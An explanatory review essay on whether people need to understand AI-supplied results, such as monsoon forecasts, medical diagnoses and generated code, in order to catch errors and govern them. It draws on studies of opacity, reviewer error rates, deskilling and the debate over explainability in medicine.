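# Whether People Must Understand AI-Supplied Results in Order to Correct and Govern Them

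## What it means to comprehend a result, and what comprehension is for

AI systems now supply forecasts, diagnoses, mathematical proofs, engineering designs and policy advice that the people who use them often cannot follow. How much this matters depends on what those people need to understand the results for. Someone who understands a result may spot a mistake in it or see that it answers the wrong question. But people also rely, often with good reason, on things they do not understand, and they can check whether a result is sound in other ways, such as testing it. Philosophers of science have argued about this since at least the 1990s, at first over computer simulations. Because of AI, the argument now extends to farming, medicine and government.

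In the early summer of 2025, Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, received a forecast on his phone of when the monsoon rains would start locally. Until then he had mostly relied on experience and local knowledge. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, he prepared earlier and switched to more profitable crops because the forecast made him confident that the season would be long enough. He was taking a risk, since seed sown on the first showers can fail if a dry spell follows.

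Tiwari had no way to follow the calculations behind the message. Researchers had combined two AI weather models with more than a century of Indian rainfall records. One model, AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learned entirely from data. The other, Google's NeuralGCM, combines physical equations with neural networks. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026), which reports the tests behind the choice of models, refers to the "black-box" nature of AI weather models. India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts to about 38 million farmers. That season, the monsoon reached the far south early, which led most people to expect early rain everywhere, but it then stalled for nearly three weeks, as the forecasts had predicted.

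### The result and the system

Whether Tiwari understood what he acted on depends on whether we mean the result or the AI system that produced it. Comprehending a result means understanding what it claims, why it holds, what it depends on and when it would fail, well enough to use and question it. Comprehending the system means understanding how the AI works internally. A person can comprehend either one without the other.

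A meteorologist, for instance, can comprehend the 2025 forecast without knowing anything about neural networks. The two AI models predicted both rain and wind. Masiwal and colleagues found that both models predicted stronger low-level winds across peninsular India and the Bay of Bengal at two weeks' lead, and weaker ones in the third week. Those winds carry the monsoon's moisture, so a specialist who sees them weaken in the forecast has a meteorological reason to expect a dry spell.

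A person can understand every part of a system and still not understand its result. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which a computer made of chains of dominoes tests whether a number is prime. Each domino pops back up after it falls. To test 641, an operator stands 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a signal runs down a certain stretch of dominoes. For 641, that stretch never falls. A spectator who can see every domino and knows how each one knocks over the next can correctly explain that those dominoes stayed up because nothing hit them, without realizing that 641 is prime.

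*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) limits this separation. It holds that a person who understands a model's decision can work out what would have happened had things been different, and that this takes some grasp of how the model works. This seems right for questions about the decision itself, such as why the AI put next week's odds at 30% and not 60%. It is less convincing for questions about the world. A meteorologist can use monsoon physics, without the model, to work out whether a stronger wind would bring the rain sooner. But to work out whether the AI's forecast would have changed along with the wind, the meteorologist needs to know something about the system, or at least to have tried it out.

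### Levels of comprehension

Comprehension of a result also comes in levels. At the lowest level, a person knows what the result claims, and even this takes some effort. The Indian messages were about the "onset" of the monsoon. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) defines onset as the first wet spell of the season that no long, crop-damaging dry spell soon follows. A farmer who took onset to mean the first rain would have acted on a misreading of the ministry's forecast. The forecasts also gave probabilities, and Aitken and colleagues note that people can interpret these but that their comprehension varies with phrasing and context.

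Even this lowest level of comprehension affects how one reads the evidence on the programme. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026) reports that 31 to 52 percent of surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar changed their planting decisions because of the forecasts. Aitken and colleagues argue that such changes are good evidence that a forecast benefits farmers, and in some ways better evidence than harvests, which depend on many other things. But their argument assumes that the farmers understood the forecast correctly, and the 31 to 52 percent includes any farmers who changed their plans after misreading the message. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, the record kept by PxD, the nonprofit that designed and tested the messages, sensibly lists recall, comprehension and use of a message as separate questions.

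Comprehending a result also means knowing what it depends on. Aitken and colleagues report that, for a region around 18 degrees north, the historical record alone gives a 9% chance that the rains will begin in the week after 26 June. Given that the rains have not yet come this year, the same record gives 42%. The two figures imply that the rains have already begun by 26 June in nearly four years out of five. Excluding those years turns 9 chances in 100 into 9 in about 21. Someone who knows that the forecast depends on whether the rains have already begun can ask whether a given forecast has taken this into account. What the blended forecast depends on also changes with how far ahead it looks, since it can rely on the AI models for the coming week and more on the historical record for four weeks ahead.

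Knowing why a result holds takes more than knowing that it is correct, and mathematicians have long distinguished the two. Henri Poincaré, whom Gupta and Pruthi quote, observed that most people who study a proof want to know why its steps come in the order they do, as well as that each step is valid. In an extreme case, many mathematicians can easily verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares, but still struggle to understand it. Verification, in this sense, establishes that a result is correct without necessarily showing why. Gupta and Pruthi take from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad a list of signs that someone understands a proof, which include being able to identify the key step, explain why a step was natural to try, and outline the overall strategy.

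The most demanding level of comprehension is being able to predict what would change the result. Earlier work used such what-if questions to test scientific understanding, and *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) extends the test to technology. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), however, ranks why-questions above what-if questions, because answering "why" means mentally undoing events that happened. For someone who has to correct or govern a result, the what-if ability seems more valuable. A meteorologist may know why the rains stalled in 2025 but have little idea whether the same signs would mean the same thing in an El Niño year.

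### Opacity, and to whom

Philosophers describe Tiwari's position as one of epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether one may believe the output. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they involve so many computations, at such speed, that no person or group could reproduce them in practice.

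Under this definition, whether something is opaque depends on the person and the time. The step that blends the two AI models with the rainfall records is a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that is opaque to most farmers but familiar to a statistician. The engineers who built AIFS know its design and training data, which Tiwari does not, but they cannot follow every calculation behind a particular forecast either. Opacity can also change over time. Humphreys points out that it would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate.

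The phrase "epistemically relevant elements" is the weak spot in the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a dilemma about it. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, scientists can know something about each of them, so the simulation is not opaque. If it is divided into millions of single additions, it is doubtful that each addition is relevant. To repair the definition, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek call a process opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand, but Beisbart finds this too narrow. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also defends a notion of opacity that comes in degrees.

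Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tying opacity to a person, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations. If so, training the user will not remove it. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, instead ties opacity to one person in particular, the decision-maker or responsible agent, who cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. This version is probably the most useful for questions of government, because an official with a week to decide gains little from an explanation that would take a year to follow.

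At their core, all these accounts describe a condition in which a person cannot know or follow all the steps that led from input to output. This condition concerns the process and does not determine how well the person can comprehend the result. Several of the philosophers Beisbart surveys, including Durán and Formanek, argue that opaque simulations can still produce knowledge.

### Four jobs and four substitutes

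People want to understand a result for at least four reasons: to catch errors, choose goals, judge tradeoffs and support the legitimacy of public decisions. The monsoon programme involved each of these in some form.

Some errors in the candidate models were visible to anyone who knew the subject. Two models, FuXi and FuXi-S2S, sometimes produced a summer with no monsoon onset at all, which is suspicious even without statistics. Other errors came out only in testing. Masiwal and colleagues compared the predicted probabilities with how often the rains had actually come, and found that most of the models were overconfident. Farmers could do little of this checking in advance. On 15 May 2026 India's weather service forecast that the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala on 26 May. It arrived on 4 June, and no farmer could have seen the mistake by looking at the forecast on 15 May.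 *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) does not attribute that forecast to the AI system, but it describes such a gap as the difference between a crop and a reseeding bill for a farmer without irrigation.

Before any of this, somebody had to decide to predict the monsoon's local onset, defined by what harms crops. The weather service already issued a skilful forecast of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, weeks ahead, but that date correlates little with the date elsewhere in the country. The decision took knowledge of farming and of what the available models could predict, but hardly any knowledge of how those models worked.

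The farmers had to weigh the tradeoffs themselves. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a 30% chance that the first rains are a false start may be too much for a farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop, but acceptable to one with a secure income from other work. The forecaster cannot decide for them without knowing their circumstances. To decide, a farmer needs a firm grasp of the claim and its odds, but can leave the physics to the meteorologists.

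A decision is legitimate if those subject to it have reason to accept it, whether or not they like it. Legitimacy required little in 2025, since any farmer could ignore the text message. But if the ministry released subsidised seed only on dates set by the same forecast, a farmer who lost a season that way could fairly ask for reasons, and some official would have to know enough to give them.

People need to understand an AI-supplied result to different degrees, depending on what their job requires. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Position*, a paper on human oversight of AI, where they propose a minimum level of understanding for each domain and role. They argue that a doctor who uses AI need not be able to diagnose without it, but must be able to list possible diagnoses, notice contradictions and recognise when to escalate a case. They conjecture that oversight fails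 abruptly once understanding drops below the minimum, but nobody can yet say where the minimum lies for a given role. They also argue, independently of this conjecture, that an institution that gives people a role in which they cannot understand enough to intervene should not hold them responsible for the outcome.

Four substitutes could take over some of this work. *Formal checking* uses software such as the proof assistant Lean to check every step of a proof or program against fixed logical rules; it suits mathematics and some software. *Testing* compares results with known outcomes, as the Indian project did with nearly 60 past monsoon seasons. *AI reviewers* examine other AI systems' answers on a human's behalf. A *track record* is the history of how often a source was right on cases whose outcomes are known. Tiwari relied on a track record when he said after the season that he would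 trust the scientists' information in future, though it was a very short one because each place has only one onset a year. All four substitutes are most directly useful for catching errors, and the ministry could not have used any of them to find out which date farmers needed to know.

### Experts, instruments and nobody

People relied on things they did not understand well before AI. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long asked whether the user of a scientific instrument needs to know what happens inside it, and that large scientific projects divide the work so that no one person understands all of it. Doctors have prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody yet knew.

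In most such cases, someone else does understand. A patient who cannot follow a diagnosis can question the doctor, the doctor can ask a specialist, and a second specialist can judge whether the first one's reasoning is sound. Humphreys argues that computation changes this, because in a growing number of fields the superior authority is no longer human, so people have to work out how to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. This is not wholly new either, since patients and doctors had to judge the drugs by their effects when nobody knew the mechanism.

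Still, much could change if no human expert understands a result. Other experts could not vet it by following the reasoning. People would discover its limits only through tests or failures, because nobody could work them out from knowledge of the subject. When something unusual happened, nobody could say which assumption no longer held. This is the situation that most worries Lin and colleagues. And an official who had to give a citizen reasons would have no expert to ask.

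With the monsoon forecasts, by contrast, a meteorologist could look at the predicted winds and see why the rains might pause, even though nobody could trace the arithmetic inside AIFS. If the models had predicted the same pause without any weather pattern that a meteorologist recognised, the ministry would have had only the models' scores on past seasons to help it decide whether to send the forecast to 38 million phones.

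## How a person who understands a result catches its errors

People who catch errors through understanding generally use a mental model of the subject to work out what else should be true if the result is correct, as a meteorologist does when checking a monsoon forecast against the predicted winds. When something does not fit, they look for the cause, then repair the result or stop relying on it.

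### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a well-known example from a medical project of the mid-1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for the simpler logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

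Another program, trained on the same data, was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (AAAS) that nobody needs a medical background to question this. Finding the cause did take medical knowledge. The doctors on the project said that the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma such a serious risk that hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

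This is a case of confounding, because the records don't separate the effect of having asthma from the effect of the care that asthmatic patients received. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11% of all patients die, and that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care but 25% would die at home. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients, which is correct for those who get intensive care. A hospital that sends asthmatic patients home because 5% is below the overall rate exposes them to a 25% risk of death.

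High accuracy could not reveal the fault, because the patients used to test the models came from the same records. The asthmatic patients among them had received the same intensive care, so a model scored better if it rated asthmatic patients as low-risk. Further testing on those records would only have made the model look more trustworthy. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that such a model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while the hospital wanted to know whom it could safely send home.

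The researchers could easily fix the logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, by changing the weight on asthma from negative to positive or to zero. They could have fixed the neural networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team used logistic regression even though it was less accurate.

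In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed one of the datasets with a newer kind of model that shows each factor's effect on risk as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and it learned the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. They were less sure about two small jumps in risk, at ages 67 and 86. Retirement might explain the first, but the second could be an artifact. This is a weakness of checking by understanding, since someone who knows a subject well can often think of a reason for a pattern that is only noise.

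The doctors caught the error because they knew enough about pneumonia to understand the result, but they also needed some access to the system. A doctor who saw only one risk score at a time would have had to notice that asthmatic patients kept getting low scores.

### When review makes results worse

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, and a little arithmetic shows how much these matter. Suppose an AI gives wrong answers at a rate *e*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The final error rate is:

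*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. The results below are for a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong answers and overturns 3% of right ones.

| AI's error rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.00% | 2.40% | 10.40% |
| 5% | 2.00% | 2.85% | 4.85% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 2.97% | 3.37% |

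This reviewer roughly halves the error rate of a poor AI, barely improves on a fairly good one, and more than triples the error rate of a very good one. The reviewer is equally skilled in each case, but a better AI supplies more right answers that the reviewer can wrongly overturn. Review helps only when the AI's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is about 4.8%. If an AI errs 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors helps only if they overturn fewer than about 6 in 1,000 of its right answers.

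So when the AI is already accurate, review by people who understand too little adds more errors than it removes. Reviewers who understand more can lower the error rate instead. Someone who corrects 90% of the AI's wrong answers and overturns only 0.5% of its right ones would bring the error rate down from 1% to about 0.6%.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Sending home an asthmatic patient who then dies is much worse than admitting someone who would have recovered at home, and a hospital might accept many needless admissions to prevent one death. A reviewer who is unsure can also ask for a second opinion instead of overruling the AI.

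Real reviewers can do worse than the one in the table. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. With these rates, the formula gives a final error rate of about 29% for the very experienced radiologists and about 38% for the inexperienced ones, who would have done better by accepting every suggestion, with an error rate of 30%. These figures do not apply directly to clinics, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and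 no patient depended on the ratings. They do suggest that expertise helps but does not give much protection against wrong suggestions.

### When the expert is wrong

Even leading specialists can reject right answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers graded AI agents by comparing their final answers with the experts' own solutions, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer was correct in every such case. If the experts had been reviewers with the final word, they would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

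Their understanding was still useful, because they could find their own mistakes once the disagreement prompted them to recheck their work. A reviewer who rechecks both answers after a disagreement will probably replace fewer correct answers with wrong ones than one who simply overrules the AI. But rechecking disagreements cannot expose a mistake that the expert and the AI share. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once, and they graded only final answers, so some correct answers may rest on faulty reasoning.

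Some of the agents' errors were easier to see than others. Two weaker models applied five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem, which an expert would spot quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler errors. In one, it used the starting data from a relevant published paper instead of the data the problem specified. If this pattern is general, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves, because the easy ones disappear first. The table above, which fixes that share at 60%, would then overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

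### Losing the ability to check

A reviewer's skill also depends on practice, which AI can take away. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured such a loss of skill among doctors. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to flag possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 earlier procedures but only 22.4% of 648 later ones. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

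The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell in every centre, though by very different amounts. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, once the AI was in routine use, procedures were randomly assigned to be done with or without it, so doctors probably did not keep the easier cases for one method. But random assignment in the later period does not make those patients comparable with the earlier ones, so a change in the mix of patients, or the season, could still explain some of the drop.

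A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between before and after was not significant after adjusting for patients and other factors. For experienced doctors, the share stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%.

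Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. AI also did not improve the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may never have relied on it much. But some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest effect. The evidence so far gives reason to suspect that unaided detection declines during regular AI use, but little reason to think that the loss is permanent.

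Spotting polyps depends mainly on attention, and a doctor can get worse at it while understanding polyps just as well. Experiments with programmers test comprehension more directly. Spinellis explains in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who don't understand unfamiliar code usually fail to change it successfully, so making the change tests their understanding. Someone who approves an AI's change faces no such test and may wrongly believe they understand it.

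Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly gave 54 computer science students one of two AI tools for building a web game. One was an agent that edited the code directly. The other was a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group worked faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

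Within the agent group, students who accepted changes file by file answered about 78% of the questions correctly, compared with about 62% for those who accepted them automatically. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. They also tended to know more about programming beforehand, so reviewing each file may not explain why they outscored the rest of the agent group. The experiment tested only students working on one small project with an older model.

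Other experiments found similar results when the AI does the writing. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored higher on the coding task, but only 48% could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 85% of those without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a trial of 52 developers by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which those who used AI while learning scored 17% lower on a later test without it.

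The effect is different when people use AI to explain code. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found almost identical comprehension scores with and without AI, 3.22 and 3.23 out of 4, though most people scored so high that the quiz could hardly have shown a difference. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with a tool that attached short explanations to newly generated code, compared with 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot. The harm therefore seems to come from letting AI do the work that would have built people's understanding, and a different tool design can avoid some of that harm.

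### A minimum level of understanding

Lin and colleagues use the term "Capability–Comprehension Gap" for when people perform better with AI while their own understanding of the task declines. They propose that an overseer in any role must at least be able to test an output beyond whether it sounds plausible, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when a case should go to someone else. They hold that strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another. To find out whether people still have them, they suggest regular exercises without AI, such as diagnosing a bug planted in a program or reviewing a patient chart that contains a deliberate error.

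The pneumonia project fits this proposal well. Its members questioned a strange rule, reconstructed how the pattern had arisen, and declined to use the neural networks because they did not know what other faults the networks had. But no single person did all of this, since the computer scientists brought the rule to the doctors, who explained it. It may therefore be more realistic to apply the minimum to a team than to each member.

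Lin and colleagues' conjecture that oversight fails abruptly below the minimum has less support, and they present no data for it. The share of radiologists who resisted wrong suggestions rose with experience, from 19.8% to 24.8% to 45.5%, and even the least experienced caught some errors. These results show no sign of a sudden collapse, though three groups in one experiment cannot rule one out in other conditions.

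A reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and overturns 3% of right answers improves accuracy when the AI errs 10% of the time but lowers it when the AI errs 1% of the time, so a minimum standard for reviewers set today may be too low after the next upgrade. Lin and colleagues argue that people must keep their understanding even when AI is very accurate, because rare failures can be serious and people get little practice handling them. That is a good reason to keep people who can step in when something goes badly wrong, but a weaker reason to let them overrule the AI in ordinary cases.

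An employer would also have to mix correct answers into the exercises and count how many the person rejects. Planted errors measure only how many wrong answers a person catches, and someone who objects to everything will catch them all. In fields like theoretical physics, the employer would first have to make sure that its own answer key was right.

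## Whether clinicians must understand an AI diagnosis to use it

Doctors have long prescribed treatments that nobody could explain. They gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that doctors don't need to understand an AI's diagnosis to use it, as long as researchers have shown that its diagnoses are accurate. If London is right, hospitals should care more about the quality of an AI's testing than about whether doctors can follow its reasoning.

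### The case for accuracy first

London begins with structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter and can calculate their effects. Outsiders can then question the design, and the engineers can improve it. If medicine were like this, patients could reasonably expect a similar explanation from a doctor who relies on AI.

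Medical knowledge is much patchier. Doctors often know from trials that a treatment works without knowing why, and London argues that the trial is then better evidence than any theory about the mechanism. Such theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed otherwise. Another plausible theory, also false, led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. In a third case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

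Doctors can't always explain their own judgments either. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, a doctor has to estimate how that changes the treatment's effect, and an equally qualified colleague might estimate differently. London sees little difference between such judgments and those of an opaque AI, except that researchers can measure the AI's accuracy more easily.

London concludes that tested accuracy should come before explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. Suppose that an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers, and a model that doctors can follow finds 85. A hospital that chooses the second model misses five more cancers in every 100, so it should be able to say what its patients gain in return. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models that brings no such gain "simply a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote the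 phrase in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* and argue that it could also describe a preference for more accurate but opaque models.

London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. The tests should use data from several settings and then measure what happens to patients, so a high score alone would not justify trusting a model. On this view, the mistake in the pneumonia project would have been to use a forecast of deaths under the usual care to decide who needed that care. Somebody has to understand the data well enough to see this, so although London's proposal removes the need to comprehend the system, developers and regulators still have to know what its results depend on.

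London also warns that doctors who can read a model might look for ways to act on links that nobody understands. One model, for example, predicted that patients whose records showed a negative cocaine test were more likely to return to hospital.

### From an accurate answer to a healthier patient

Hatherley and colleagues accept that doctors rely on many things they cannot explain, but they deny that a more accurate AI necessarily makes patients healthier, because a doctor still has to interpret its advice and act on it. People sometimes keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

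To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that doctors alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque AI is right 92% of the time, but doctors follow it in only half of cases, so they are right about 86% of the time. A more readable AI is right 89% of the time, and doctors follow it in 90% of cases, so they are right about 88% of the time. (These results assume that doctors are no more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice.) The less accurate AI leads to more correct diagnoses, but only because doctors follow it more often. If training or experience led them to follow the opaque AI just as often, the opaque AI would lead to more correct diagnoses instead. Hatherley and colleagues recognise that doctors' preference for the readable AI might be mere prejudice, but argue that designers would still have to take account of it.

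They also question whether hospitals have to choose between accuracy and readability. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models usually do as well as opaque ones on structured data such as medical records. The 2015 pneumonia analysis supports this, since its readable model was slightly more accurate than the other models. London's objection applies only where the opaque model is more accurate, which a hospital has to check for each task.

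Another reply, from Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) in *Machine learning in medicine*, is that accuracy figures will not reveal every serious flaw. They cite a model that told wolves from huskies perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. Testers could have caught the flaw with pictures of wolves on grass, but they would first have had to suspect that the model was relying on snow.

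Still, testers don't always need to see how an algorithm works. Yoon and colleagues describe how researchers discovered that an algorithm used on millions of Americans was biased against Black patients. The company kept the algorithm's workings secret, so the researchers relied on large, detailed datasets and ingenuity. Yoon and colleagues think the job would have been noticeably easier if the researchers could have seen the algorithm's reasoning. On this view, understanding helps testers decide what to test, which is compatible with most of London's argument.

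### What the doctor can tell the patient

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) observe in *Critical Engagement* that most arguments for transparency in medicine start from what doctors owe their patients. A patient who learns that she has a serious illness may well ask how the doctor knows. A good answer can help her accept the diagnosis and persist with a treatment that makes her feel worse, and it treats her as someone entitled to an answer. A doctor who can only say that the computer is usually right cannot give her a good answer. This argument contradicts London's claim that patients care most about whether a treatment works.

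Supporters of this argument can also say that lithium is a poor comparison. A doctor who prescribes it doesn't know how it works, but does know why this patient should take it. The patient has a condition that lithium treated effectively in trials, and resembles the people in those trials. When an opaque AI recommends a treatment, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

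The comparison seems to hold despite this objection when researchers have tested the AI on similar patients. The doctor can then say that the AI was right for perhaps nine in ten people like this one, which is close to what she could say about lithium. The comparison fails when an AI combines scattered evidence to recommend a drug that nobody has tried for the illness. The doctor then knows neither the mechanism nor any trial result. To act on the advice, she would need some independent way to confirm it, or a patient with so few options left that an untested idea was worth the risk.

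Many of a patient's questions are also about the result rather than the AI system. If an AI spots a tumour on a scan and a biopsy confirms it, the doctor can explain the diagnosis from the biopsy. Doctors do seem to owe patients an answer, but they can often give one using ordinary medical knowledge. People also don't always put explanation first. In a study cited by Hatherley and colleagues, citizens' juries, which are groups of ordinary people who deliberate on a policy question, were less inclined to put explanation ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

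### Learning from the AI's reasons

Lim and colleagues accept London's point that researchers can establish whether a model is accurate and fair without knowing how it works. But they argue that understanding still has value, because a doctor who sees the reasons for an AI's diagnosis can use them to improve her own judgment.

In Lim and colleagues' main example, a doctor favours one treatment and the AI recommends another. She sees that the AI gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and finds a genetic risk she had overlooked. She changes her mind and knows more when she meets the next patient. With an opaque AI, she would have to either overrule a system that is probably better than she is or abandon her own conclusion without knowing what was wrong with it. Lim and colleagues think that if she abandoned it, she would lose some integrity as well as a chance to learn.

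They claim only that this is one reason to prefer transparent AI, and that greater accuracy could outweigh it. They also accept that this reason counts for less in an emergency, when there may not be time to study the AI's reasons.

The example works because the explanation is true and makes medical sense. Lim and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an AI recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because the patient likes to play badminton. They suggest that badminton might stand for an active lifestyle, and that the doctor could use it to start a conversation about what the patient wants. But then the doctor supplies the reason herself, and she could probably have done the same if the AI had cited gardening. Lim and colleagues rightly worry about a similar problem with using a second AI to write justifications for the first one's decisions. They compare the second AI to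 a hired rhetorician who can defend any conclusion.

### Experiments with explanations

So far, experiments suggest that explanations add little to what doctors gain from the AI's answer alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. When an explanation led surgeons to change their answer, 31% of the changes were wrong.

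*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the AI's dose and a list of the factors behind it. At least a week passed between rounds. The researchers measured error as the difference between the clinician's dose and one chosen by three specialists.

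| What the clinicians saw | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information only | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| The AI's dose as well | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| The AI's dose and an explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The clinicians did significantly better with the explained advice than alone, but the difference between plain and explained advice was too small to rule out chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the four junior clinicians, though the other clinicians also became more confident. Everyone did the rounds in the same order with the same cases, so practice may account for part of the gain.

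He and colleagues then kept the AI's recommended dose in ten further cases but, without telling the clinicians, replaced the explanation with nonsense made by shuffling which factor had which effect. The benefit of the AI, which they scored by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior doctors were affected most. The clinicians evidently took the nonsense seriously, since it would have done no harm if they had ignored it, and many failed to see that it was wrong.

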